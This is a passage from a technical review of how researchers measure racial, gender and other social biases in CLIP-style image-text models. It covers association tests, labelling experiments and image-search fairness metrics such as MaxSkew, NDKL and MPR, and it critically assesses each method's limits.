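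Hamidieh and colleagues tested four CLIP models. In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the crime word most closely associated with Middle Eastern people was "terrorist" (effect 1.05). For Black people it was "felon" (0.37), for White people "psychopath" (0.32) and for Latino people "gang-related" (0.20). The first association is about three times as strong as the next, but the researchers present them together as evidence that the model flags minority groups as dangerous. Every group has a closest word in every category, even when the association is negligible. For women, the closest crime word was "abnormal", with an effect of 0.02.

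Some strong associations are not stereotypes. "Princess" had an effect size of 1.09 for women, but a princess is female by definition. The associations of "ambitious" with men (0.53) and "bossy" with women (0.60) are better evidence of stereotyping, because a face doesn't show whether someone is ambitious or bossy.

The researchers also looked at race and gender together. More than half of the 100 faces closest to "a photo of a homemaker" were those of Indian women, who would make up about 7% of a random selection from FairFace. Separate tests for race and gender would have missed how concentrated this association was. A CLIP model debiased for gender had the most racial bias of the four models, but its architecture differed from that of the original CLIP model they tested, so debiasing may not be the only cause.

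So-B-IT still depends on people's choices about which words to include. Its list combines words from earlier studies with about 40% of the words GPT-3.5 suggested, and the paper acknowledges that the list has a Western focus.

Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, extended the tests to religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation. For their benchmark, MMBias, they searched Flickr by keyword and collected 250 photographs for each of 14 groups. They used CLIP to compare the photographs with pleasant and unpleasant words, and also ran a text-only version that compared phrases such as "This is a Muslim person" with the same kinds of words. In the table, a positive number means that the first group was closer to the unpleasant words.

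| Groups compared | Using photographs | Using phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim and Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| Jewish and Christian | 1.69 | 1.24 |
| Muslim and Buddhist | 1.62 | 0.69 |
| Jewish and Buddhist | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| Arab and American | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| LGBTQ and heterosexual | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| Mental disability and no disability | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| Physical disability and no disability | 1.25 | 1.03 |

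These effects are very large. When the two groups are the same size, the largest possible effect is 2, which occurs only if all the photographs within each group have the same score. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 1.72 means a random photograph from the Muslim set would lean further towards unpleasant words than one from the Christian set about 99% of the time.

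The photographs may account for part of this. A keyword search for a religion can return pictures of war, poverty or weddings, and matching those with unpleasant or pleasant words would be accurate. The closest words to the heterosexual set were "love", "loved" and "cherished", which suggests that the set contains many pictures of affectionate couples. The closest word to the physical disability set was "paralyzed", which may correctly describe some of the people shown.

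The phrases avoid this problem and still produced large effects for most comparisons, so the photographs cannot fully explain the results. But the effect for Jewish and Buddhist people fell from 1.61 to 0.31 without the photographs. MMBias is therefore good evidence that CLIP's text encoder associates some groups with unpleasantness, but weaker evidence about how CLIP treats two people who differ only in religion or sexual orientation.

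### Changing one feature of a face at a time

Even close-up portraits differ in many ways besides race and gender. If the women in a collection smile more than the men, the effect of smiling may look like an effect of gender. To address this, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran something close to a controlled experiment with synthetic faces in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*.

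They used an existing set of pictures built from 100 computer-generated faces. Each face has six versions, showing an Asian, Black or White woman or man, that are as alike as possible in everything else. Each version also appears at nine other ages, with nine other expressions from frowning to smiling, in seven other kinds of lighting and in four other head positions. That makes 30 pictures of each version and 18,000 in all. When the set was made, nine people rated each picture to check that the intended changes had worked.

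Hausladen and colleagues compared the pictures with adjectives from two psychological theories of how people judge strangers. The adjectives cover warmth ("friendly"), competence ("intelligent"), status ("powerful"), beliefs ("traditional") and their opposites or near-opposites. The researchers put each adjective into four sentence templates and subtracted the score for the same sentence without it. For one template, the measure is:

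$$\Delta=\cos(i,\text{“a photo of a friendly person”})-\cos(i,\text{“a photo of a person”})$$

The subtraction matters because CLIP's scores for the plain sentence already differed by group. They were highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men. Without the subtraction, a group whose pictures score higher with every sentence about a person would seem to be associated with every trait.

So-B-IT doesn't make this correction, so some of its results may partly reflect how well a group's photographs match any caption. For example, the political word closest to Black faces was "populist", with an effect of −0.07, so even the best match was slightly below the average for other people. This would be expected if those photographs scored low with every caption. Tests that compare pleasant with unpleasant words largely avoid the problem, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any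 general advantage.

Race, gender and age all affected the scores for the synthetic faces, but expression affected them more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. The largest differences were between individual faces in the same group. In a test with only a handful of photographs per group, these individual differences could easily look like bias.

As a face went from a frown to a smile, it generally moved closer to positive words and further from negative ones, much as a human observer would judge it more favorably. Changes in lighting and head position instead raised or lowered the scores for positive and negative words together. They seem to affect how clearly CLIP can match a face to any description, without making the person seem nicer or nastier.

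Of the six groups, Black women had the weakest match with competence words when frowning and the strongest when smiling most broadly. Averaging over all expressions would hide much of this effect of expression, because the low scores for frowning faces would offset the high scores for smiling ones. Black women's match with competence also fell most steeply with age. It fell less for White women and stayed roughly level for men.

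The researchers repeated the analysis with real photographs, 38,744 from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace. Conventional bias scores were broadly similar to those for the synthetic faces. In the two-group comparisons, for example, the effect for Asian and Black faces was 0.68 in the synthetic set, 0.64 in FairFace and 0.60 in UTKFace. But the distinctive age pattern for Black women did not appear in either set of photographs. Hausladen and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose, which is plausible given how strongly those features affected the scores.

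The experiment can support causal conclusions that the other tests cannot, but only to the extent that the generator changed one thing at a time. The researchers found small leftover differences in brightness; for example, backgrounds were lightest in the pictures of Asian people and darkest in those of White people. The pictures of different ages all have the same expression, lighting and pose, so the study can't show whether smiling has a different effect on older faces. It tested only one CLIP model, a small version of OpenAI's original, and the pattern for Black women needs to be checked in newer encoders.

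### What a low score can miss

A small effect in the tests above does not show that a model is safe, although a large one counts as evidence of a stereotype. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) proved this for word embeddings in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, and the formula is the same for images.

Take four photographs and score each by its similarity to pleasant words minus its similarity to unpleasant ones:

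| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Man | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |

The test can detect only differences in average score between the groups the auditor chose. Here the bias depends on gender and age together, so a test that compares women with men gives $d=0$ because the averages are equal, even though the older woman scores 0.08 below the older man.

The test also cannot detect a bias that both groups share. If photographs of men and photographs of women lean towards "criminal" equally on average, the difference between the groups is zero. If every photograph has the same score, the denominator is also zero and $d$ is undefined.

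The effect size $d$ also depends on how much scores vary within each group. Suppose women average +0.01 and men −0.01. If everyone scores exactly their group's average, $d$ is 2. If scores typically vary by 0.05 within each group, $d$ falls to about 0.4, although the gap between women and men is the same. A debiasing method could therefore lower $d$ merely by making the scores noisier, and the model with the lower $d$ does not necessarily have the smaller gap.

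Defenders of the test can reply that it is meant to detect bias, and that nobody should use it to certify a model as fair. Schröder and colleagues largely agree. They consider high effect sizes a reliable sign of bias, but they don't consider the test useful for measuring how much bias there is or for comparing models. On that reading, the result of −0.01 for White and Black faces in the pronoun test is weak evidence that bias is absent, while the effect of 0.52 for "patriotic" on the same faces is still a real finding.

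That defence holds only if positive results are trustworthy, and the geometry of the embeddings can make them unreliable. In many language models, embeddings occupy a narrow part of the space, so unrelated words have high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the average similarity between randomly chosen embeddings was 0.997. In such a space, a few directions with large variation dominate the scores and can mask meaningful differences in other directions.

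Ono and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the embeddings so that they varied equally in every direction. They ran ten standard word tests on each of seven language models. The correction changed whether the result was statistically significant in more than 30% of the 70 combinations, and made some effects larger and others smaller. They did not test image encoders, but CLIP's similarities also fall in a narrow range, so an auditor should check whether a borderline result holds after the same correction before reporting it as a stereotype.

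## Experiments that ask the model to label people

Association tests compare average similarities, and a difference in averages may be too small to affect what a user sees. In a labelling experiment, the auditor instead runs zero-shot labelling on a set of portraits and counts how often the model assigns each label to each group.

### OpenAI's test with crime and animal labels

In an early experiment of this kind, OpenAI gave its own model, CLIP, 10,000 portraits from FairFace and a list of 21 labels (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating CLIP*). Fourteen labels named a race and a gender. The other seven, none of which a portrait could justify, were three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

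| Perceived group | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces almost twice as often as to Indian faces, the group with the next highest rate. It gave crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, with Black faces fourth. Readers can easily confuse the two results and wrongly conclude that CLIP labeled Black people as criminals most often.

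Adding the columns together would also hide a difference between groups. Nearly half the harmful labels for Black people were non-human, compared with less than a fifth for White people. But the totals for Black, White and Indian faces all lie between 30% and 32%, so a single rate of "harmful labels" would make CLIP's results look similar for all three.

CLIP's high rate of crime labels for White faces is surprising, because Girrbach and colleagues found White people underrepresented beside crime words in LAION-400M. OpenAI trained CLIP on different data, but part of the result may also arise because CLIP assigns each face only its highest-scoring label. Suppose two faces both score 0.22 with "criminal", but one scores 0.25 with the label for its own race and gender and the other scores 0.21. CLIP would label only the second face "criminal", although both are equally close to the word.

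The label "White" may often compete weakly for White faces, even though it fits. When Wolfe and colleagues blended faces of different races, the images' similarity to that label barely changed with the blend. For East Asian faces, the fitting label may compete strongly. Testing this explanation would require the similarity scores, but Agarwal and colleagues reported only the final labels.

CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces. It also gave one to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60. The youngest group also had the highest rate of non-human labels, at 14%.

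### Adding the word "child"

The 14 ordinary labels described men and women, so none fitted a child. Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and repeated the test. The share of people aged 10 to 19 given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, the share barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The young faces were as close to "thief" and "gorilla" as before, but "child" now outscored those words. This is the study's most useful result for a company deploying the model, because adding one harmless word halved a serious error without retraining. However, the errors return if a user deletes the word. People are more likely to be given a harmful label on the list when no other label describes them.

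The length of the list also affects the results for harmless labels. When CLIP had to name the celebrity in a photograph, it was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from and 43.3% with 1,000.

### Thresholds and the members of Congress

Many products tag a picture with every label whose probability exceeds a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues tested this method on photographs of members of the US Congress, using 300 occupations as candidate labels and thresholds of 4% and 0.5%.

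With a probability threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". Lowering the threshold to 0.5% introduced labels such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

If CLIP had spread its probability evenly over the 300 occupations, each would have received 0.33%, so the lower threshold admits labels that are only slightly above an even share. With a temperature of 0.01, the similarity score of a label at 4% is only about 0.02 higher than that of a label at 0.5%. A tool that displays only the top label would never show "housekeeper" for these women, but a photo archive that stores every tag above a low threshold might return a congresswoman to someone searching for housekeepers.

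The researchers also tested CLIP using as labels all the tags that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "newsreader", "television presenter" and "judge".

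With this list, lowering the threshold to 0.5% made the occupation labels less one-sided. "Executive" now appeared for women too, and the labels most typical of men shifted to words such as "suit" and "tie". The same change had brought out stereotypes with the list of occupations. An auditor therefore needs to test the threshold the product will use.

This bias comes from which facts CLIP selects about a person, such as a woman's hair colour or a man's profession. Many of the tags about appearance are probably accurate, so counting errors would not reveal it.

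### Labels in ten languages

OpenAI's tests used English labels, but developers also adapt CLIP for other languages. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver tested SigLIP 2 and three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. They used portraits from FairFace and from PATA, an image set for testing stereotypes. Every model had a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline.

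The language used also changed how often the models gave people non-human labels. On FairFace, M-CLIP did so for 0.39% of portraits with English labels and 3.76% with labels in Xhosa, a South African language. For NLLB-CLIP the figures were 0.18% and 2.27%. Much of the increase may come from the models' poor coverage of Xhosa, because a model that can barely process the labels will assign them more or less at random. If so, the remedy would be better language coverage more than debiasing, though the labels are just as insulting to the people pictured.

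Languages with strong grammatical gender, such as Spanish and French, magnified every type of bias the study measured. The grammar of the labels may cause some of this effect. The French word for "person", *personne*, is feminine even when it refers to a man, and adjectives must agree with it. In the French prompts, "benevolent" became the feminine *bienveillante*, while "trustworthy" became *fiable*, which is the same in both genders. A model could match *bienveillante* with women because of the word's ending, without associating benevolence with women. Rerunning the test with a masculine noun such as *individu* would help show how much of the effect comes from grammar.

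Al Sahili and colleagues found that NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2, which each use one text encoder for all their languages, carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. The languages tested included Turkish, Persian and Finnish. Models with looser links between languages largely avoided this.

SigLIP 2 showed less skew for words about warmth and power, but it kept the crime associations found in English and strengthened them in Xhosa. A developer who audited only the English version, or only the warmth words, would have missed this. The comparisons between kinds of language are less certain because they rest on ten languages that also differ in how much training data they have. An AI model translated the labels, so translation errors may also affect the results.

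### Which faces fit a profession

In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) reversed the procedure of choosing a label for each face. They took a label such as "Photo of a dentist" and found the 100 FairFace portraits closest to it. They did this for 33 healthcare jobs with two OpenAI CLIP models and two OpenCLIP models.

| Job | Average male share of the top 100 | Range across the four models |
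|---|---|---|
| Ambulance driver | 91% | 88–95% |
| Hospital guard | 83% | 77–92% |
| Paramedic | 76% | 73–79% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 13–81% |
| Gynecologist or obstetrician | 42% | 24–67% |
| Hospital receptionist | 10% | 0–28% |
| Nurse | 4% | 1–10% |

The results for nurse and ambulance driver were consistent across all four models. For dermatologists, the male share was 78% and 24% in the two OpenAI models and 81% and 13% in the two OpenCLIP models, so the average was 49% even though no model was balanced. The models in each pair came from the same developer and the same training collection but still differed, so an audit of one version does not cover the other.

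Indian faces were the largest group for 28 of the 33 jobs in one OpenCLIP model, and for 18 and 14 jobs in the two OpenAI models. This lead across so many unrelated jobs may have little to do with medicine, because Siddiqui and colleagues, unlike Hausladen and colleagues, did not subtract each face's score for a plain sentence. Their finding that Black women often ranked high for "midwife" is better evidence of a specific association. Black faces made up 39% of the top results for that job and 7% for "surgeon".

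The study also gives each job a bias score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' shares of the top 100, $\hat p$, and equal shares, $b$:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac12 D(\hat p\,\|\,m)+\frac12 D(b\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\frac{\hat p+b}{2},\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A score of zero means that every group has an equal share. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude from these scores that age is the strongest bias, because adults aged 20 to 49 dominated almost every job. But equal shares are the wrong standard for age, since they would require a third of the cardiologists to be under 20. The maximum score also rises with the number of groups, so comparing the raw scores for age and gender exaggerates the importance of age. With natural logarithms, a top 100 made up of only one group scores 0.22 for two genders, 0.32 for three age bands and 0.48 for seven races.

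### When the label has a right answer

A label for a visible object is either right or wrong, so auditors can use such labels to look for performance disparities. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) tests how well CLIP recognises 408 kinds of object in 25,215 photographs that also show people. The metric is average precision, which scores a ranking. For example, the software sorts photographs by their similarity to "necktie", and the score is 100 if every photograph with a necktie ranks above every photograph without one.

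CLIP was better at finding neckties in photographs of men than in photographs of women. It found some other objects more reliably in photographs of men, and others more reliably in photographs of women. These gaps largely cancelled out in the average over all objects, which is the usual summary figure, so CLIP looked fair. Hall and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of photographs, and 20 objects had gaps of more than five points in the same direction in both collections. Two other systems that use CLIP, one to locate objects and one to label individual pixels, had gaps in the same direction for many of the objects.

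The necktie result is partly due to the test data. Some of the objects labelled as neckties in photographs of women were halter swimsuits that tie at the neck, so missing them was hardly an error. Average precision also depends on how common an object is. A random ranking scores about 20 if 20% of the photographs contain a necktie, but about 2 if 2% do. Since men wear more neckties, part of the gap could remain even if CLIP recognised neckties equally well on everyone.

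A larger disparity appears when the picture contains less information. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) asked CLIP to label people in smartphone photographs as male or female. With the full face visible, one CLIP model correctly labelled 97.6% of men and 93.7% of women. With only the area around the eyes visible, it correctly labelled 98.8% of men and 54.9% of women. The model chose "male" whenever it was in doubt, so its accuracy fell only for women. An auditor who looked only at the overall accuracy of 76%, or tested only clear portraits, would have missed this disparity.

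### Why audits disagree about which group fares worst

In the OpenAI test, CLIP gave White and Indian faces the most crime labels. Hamidieh and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model and found that its strongest crime association, by far, was between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist". Both results can be correct, because the models learned from different image collections and the researchers chose different words. The OpenAI list did not include "terrorist". Because stereotypes often link a particular crime to a particular group, the ranking of groups in a general "crime" category depends on which crimes the auditor included.

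Changing the model can also reverse a result. *Data Matters Most* found that a larger encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increased it in OpenCLIP. The choice of photographs can affect the result too, because the groups in a collection may differ in expression or lighting as well as race.

Findings that recur despite such differences deserve the most confidence, including the association of nurses with women and the tendency to give dehumanising labels to people with dark skin. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a study by Hazirbas and colleagues in which CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, were four to seven times as likely to associate darker-skinned people with harmful labels such as "cockroach" and "pig". No comparable evidence supports a general ranking of racial groups by how often these models link them with crime.

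### Is a forced choice artificial?

One objection to the OpenAI test is that CLIP could not decline to choose a label. The same problem arises with ordinary labels. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP sorted computer-generated faces into four racial categories with about 95% accuracy, but it always chose one of the four, while a dedicated classifier placed 2.5% of the faces in other categories. The OpenAI test also offered "gorilla" as a description of a person, which few developers would knowingly do, so it may seem designed to produce offensive results.

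Agarwal and colleagues reply that any developer can write a category and CLIP will return some result. This is persuasive because developers could plausibly use such labels. A security company might well type "suspicious person". The developer of a photo-organising program has good reason to include both people and animals in its list of categories, and an earlier image-recognition program tagged Black people as gorillas.

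The objection is stronger against the exact percentages. The 14.4% figure came from a test with 21 labels, and adding another could change it, so it does not predict how often a product will insult someone. A difference between groups is more convincing if it persists when the list of labels changes. Agarwal and colleagues published that comparison for age but not for race.

A company that fixes the list of labels can test every label on it before release. If users can type their own labels, no audit can cover them all, so the auditor has to test a sample that includes both the labels users are likely to write and the ones that would do the most harm.

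## Experiments on image search

Image search ranks many pictures against one phrase, whereas a labelling test compares several labels with one picture. The search tool encodes every picture in the collection once and stores the embeddings. When a user types a phrase, the tool encodes it and shows the pictures with the highest similarity. The tool applies no minimum score, so it fills the page even if nothing in the collection fits the phrase.

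Auditors take a pool of photographs labelled by perceived group, enter a neutral query such as "a photo of a doctor", and count how many of the top results show each group. In a pool of close-up portraits, nothing shows who is a doctor, so each group's share of the top results should roughly match its share of the pool if the ranking is unbiased. Portraits make this a severe test because they lack the coats and equipment that would determine much of the ranking in a hospital's photo library.

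Deciding which queries are neutral takes judgement. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) accept that a search for "19th century dockworker" should return mostly men. For their tests, they chose adjectives such as "smart" and "criminal" and left out pairs such as "happy" and "sad", because a person's facial expression could justify the match.

### MaxSkew and NDKL

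The usual measures come from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined them for the tool that recruiters use to search LinkedIn, and Berg and colleagues brought them to image-text models. For a group $g$, the skew among the top $k$ results is

$$\text{Skew}_g@k=\ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of those results and $q_g$ is its reference share, meaning the share it ought to have. MaxSkew is the highest skew of any group.

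Suppose that 70 of the top 100 results for "doctor" show men, and that the pool is evenly split. The skew is $\ln(0.7/0.5)\approx 0.34$ for men and $\ln(0.3/0.5)\approx -0.51$ for women, so MaxSkew is 0.34. (The base of the logarithm matters when comparing studies. Geyik and colleagues give a skew of −0.3 for a group with half its reference share, but that is the base-10 value. The natural logarithm in their definition gives −0.69.)

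MaxSkew measures the skew of the most favoured group, so it can be low even when another group is excluded. If a pool contains seven equally common groups and the results omit one but represent the other six equally, MaxSkew is only $\ln(7/6)\approx 0.15$. Geyik and colleagues therefore also define MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group, which would reveal the omission.

MaxSkew can never be negative, so chance also raises it. If a tool ranked an evenly split pool of men and women at random, MaxSkew would average about 0.21 for the top 10 results, 0.08 for the top 100 and 0.02 for the top 1,000. A score of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable in a short list of results but strong evidence of skew in a long one.

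Neither measure takes account of the order within the top $k$, although users mostly look at the first few pictures. The normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL, does. It compares the mix of groups with the reference shares after the first result, after the first two, and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_g p_g^{(i)}\ln\frac{p_g^{(i)}}{q_g},\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

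Here $n$ is the length of the list and $p_g^{(i)}$ is the group's share of the first $i$ results. For a list of four pictures showing a man, a man, a woman and a woman, in that order, with reference shares of one half, MaxSkew over all four is zero but NDKL is 0.45. If men and women alternate, NDKL falls to 0.28. It can't reach zero, because the first picture shows only one gender. Swapping all the men and women would leave NDKL unchanged, so an auditor also needs the skews to know which group the ranking favours.

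### The first tests with neutral queries

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested CLIP on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They made the captions gender-neutral and used them as search queries, so "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". They labeled a picture male if its original captions contained masculine words and no feminine ones, and female if the reverse was true.

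For each query, they subtracted the number of female pictures among the top $K$ from the number of male ones, then divided the difference by the total of both. Their measure, Bias@K, is the average over all queries. For the top ten results, it was 0.26 on a COCO test set of 1,000 pictures and 0.36 on Flickr30K. If every query had returned the same mix of men and women, these scores would mean that 63% and 68% of the gendered results showed men.

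Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* that Bias@K can hide stereotypes when averaged across queries. If 70 of 100 results for "doctor" show men and 70 of 100 for "nurse" show women, the scores are +0.4 and −0.4. Their average is zero, so a tool that follows both stereotypes looks perfectly fair. Averaging men's log skews hardly helps, since 0.34 and −0.51 average to −0.09, a slight lean towards women. MaxSkew still shows the imbalance, because it is 0.34 for both queries and so averages 0.34.

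Berg and colleagues switched to MaxSkew and NDKL after finding that the effect size from association tests varied too much with the model, the photographs and small changes in wording. They tested nine models on FairFace portraits and measured gender skew in the top 1,000 results. MaxSkew was between 0.19 and 0.23 for four of OpenAI's CLIP models and 0.29 for a model trained on far less data. If the image pool is evenly split by gender, a MaxSkew of 0.19 means that about 60% of the results show the favoured gender, and 0.29 means about 67%.

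Berg and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that more training data reduces bias. One model trained on 15 million image-text pairs had a bias score of 0.21, lower than one of the OpenAI models trained on 400 million. The training collections differed in content as well as size.

Searches for roles and occupations produced larger skews. Ali and colleagues searched the same kind of portraits for terms such as "CEO", "nurse" and "criminal", and scored each result list by its largest absolute skew. For gender, the average score in the top 100 results was 1.64, which corresponds to about 90 pictures of one gender and 10 of the other. They call this measure Skew, but its values can't be compared directly with MaxSkew, because a 90–10 split scores 1.61 on Skew and 0.59 on MaxSkew.

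The result for race in the top ten images is much less informative. The score was 2.66 for every query, which is the score a missing group gets if the software replaces its zero share with 1%. Ten random picks from seven equally common groups would leave out at least one group about 90% of the time, so almost any model would score close to 2.66.

Ali and colleagues also searched a collection of photographs of people at work, including chefs, judges and pilots. Of CLIP's top ten results, 99% showed the right profession, but the numbers of men and women differed by 80 percentage points on average, or roughly nine pictures to one. This imbalance would not show up in a test of accuracy alone. The collection had no gender labels, and one of the researchers labelled only the retrieved pictures by hand, so the imbalance could come from CLIP or from the collection itself, if it contained few female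 pilots, for example.

### Bias in the model and imbalance in the collection

Wang and colleagues did not compare their COCO results with the share of men in the pool, so those results have the same problem. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) used 10,923 gender-labelled COCO pictures, 71% of which show men. The collection alone could therefore produce a male majority in the results. The 63% figure is not directly comparable with the 71%, because Bias@K scores a query that returns no gendered pictures as perfectly balanced, which pulls the average towards zero.

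To separate the two causes, Lazzaro and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the share of men in the image pool. Each pool held 3,000 pictures, of which 30%, 50% or 70% showed men. Each query was the caption of one photograph, with 250 queries for photographs of women and 250 for photographs of men. They measured how often the top five results included the right photograph, and what share of the five showed a person of the same gender as the person in it.

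Many of the captions used as queries mention the person's gender, so a man in the results for "a woman on a bicycle" is a mistake. The experiment therefore measures whom these mistakes affect, not stereotypes about jobs or character. The table gives the results for one of OpenAI's CLIP models.

| Men in the pool | Gap in how often results match the query's gender | Which queries do better |
|---|---|---|
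| 50% | 3.7 points | Those for women |
| 30% | 23.6 points | Those for women |
| 70% | 15.1 points | Those for men |

The balanced pool isolates the model's own gender bias, which is small. The results from the two unbalanced pools are consistent with the model adding about 4 points in favour of women in every pool, and the imbalance adding about 19 points towards whichever gender is more common. In this test, the make-up of the collection affected the results several times as much as the model did.

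A balanced pool did not remove every gap. Lazzaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with light-skinned and dark-skinned people, using pools of 975 pictures because COCO contains so few dark-skinned people. In the balanced pool, the match rates for skin tone differed by only 2.7 points. But the same CLIP model ranked the right photograph first about 10 points more often when it showed a light-skinned person. This gap varied by several points between random samples of queries, but another CLIP model and BLIP-2 also did better on pictures of light-skinned people. Adding pictures of dark-skinned people to a collection can therefore correct who appears in the results but still leave the model less accurate on those pictures.

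### Do association scores predict search results?

Image search can also test whether association tests predict anything a user would see. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared association tests with search measurements in two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2, across six groups: Asian, Black and White women, and Asian, Black and White men.

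One of their experiments used 1,000 portraits of each group, which they made by blending faces of people in that group from the Chicago Face Database. For each portrait, they calculated an association score, the single-image effect size with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. They then used the portrait to search a collection of sentences such as "This is the word happy", built from about 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness. The search outcome was the average rating of the words in the 500 closest sentences.

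For each group, the researchers compared association scores with search outcomes using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the portraits in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A high correlation means that the portraits with the least pleasant associations also tended to retrieve the least pleasant words.

Eight experiments of this kind produced 114 analyses, with an average correlation of 0.83. Four of the experiments used pictures to search for text, and four used text to search for pictures. Forty-two of the analyses were baselines, which checked, for example, whether pleasant words retrieved pleasant pictures. The other 72 tested for bias, and their correlation averaged about 0.82. The experiment closest to ordinary image search used pleasant and unpleasant words as queries and counted whose portraits came back. Its correlation averaged 0.78.

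Some of this agreement is expected because the association score and the search ranking come from the same embeddings. A portrait closer to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones will usually be closer to other pleasant words too, and the search returns the closest images. A high average correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were independent.

Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, because the correlation varies between groups. When they used phrases naming a group to search for pleasant and unpleasant pictures, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share about three-quarters of their variation in rank order for White women, but only a little over a quarter for Black and Asian men. An auditor who relied on association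 scores would therefore predict BLIP-2's search results much better for White women than for Black or Asian men.

The finding doesn't show which groups the search results treat worst, because a high correlation means only that the results follow the associations, favourable or not. The pattern also changes with the task. When the models retrieved portraits from phrases naming a group, BLIP-2's correlation was only 0.53 for White women, compared with 0.86 for Black women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that writers seldom specify that a woman is White, and that they mention Asian and Black men less often than White men. They support this with word counts from Google's collection of digitised books, but those books may differ from the captions used to train the models.

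Ghate and colleagues also report that the larger CLIP model generally had higher correlations than the smaller one, and warn that bigger models pass on more bias. This result is tentative because they compared only two sizes. The higher correlations could also mean that the larger model's similarity scores are more consistent, regardless of how strong its stereotypes are. All the experiments used the embeddings without further training, and Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies that found weak links between the two kinds of bias after developers had fine-tuned a model for a task.

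Search results can be skewed even when images of men and women have the same average similarity to the query, because a search shows only the top of the ranking. Suppose the average similarity to "doctor" is the same for both groups, but the standard deviation is 20% larger for men. If the scores follow bell curves and the pool is evenly split, men will take about two-thirds of the places in the top 3.5%. Ali and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested a debiasing method. It removed nearly all the significant differences in average similarity between groups, but some result lists were still skewed.

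### Groups defined by more than one trait

Counting one trait at a time can also make a skewed page look balanced. If a search returns 50 White women and 50 Black men, the results are evenly split by gender and by race, but contain no Black women and no White men. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, propose a measure for such cases:

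$$\text{MPR}=\max_{c\in C}\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in R}c(x)-\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\right|$$

Here $R$ is the set of $k$ results and $Q$ is the reference population. In the simplest version, each $c$ stands for one group and equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. MPR is then the largest gap between any group's share of the results and its share of the reference population. If each of the four groups in the example should make up 25% of the results, MPR is 0.25. The set $C$ can also contain more complex rules, such as decision trees over race, gender and age, so the auditor doesn't have to list every combination in advance.

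Oesterling and colleagues ran ten occupation queries on UTKFace, a public collection of face photographs, using ordinary CLIP rankings. The table gives each group's average share of the top 50 results.

| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Indian | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Black | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Asian | 10.8% | 4.0% |
| Other | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Indian people made up 24% of the results, but Indian women accounted for only one or two pictures in 50. The shares varied widely between queries, especially for Indian men, so a few occupations may have caused much of the imbalance. The make-up of UTKFace may also explain part of it.

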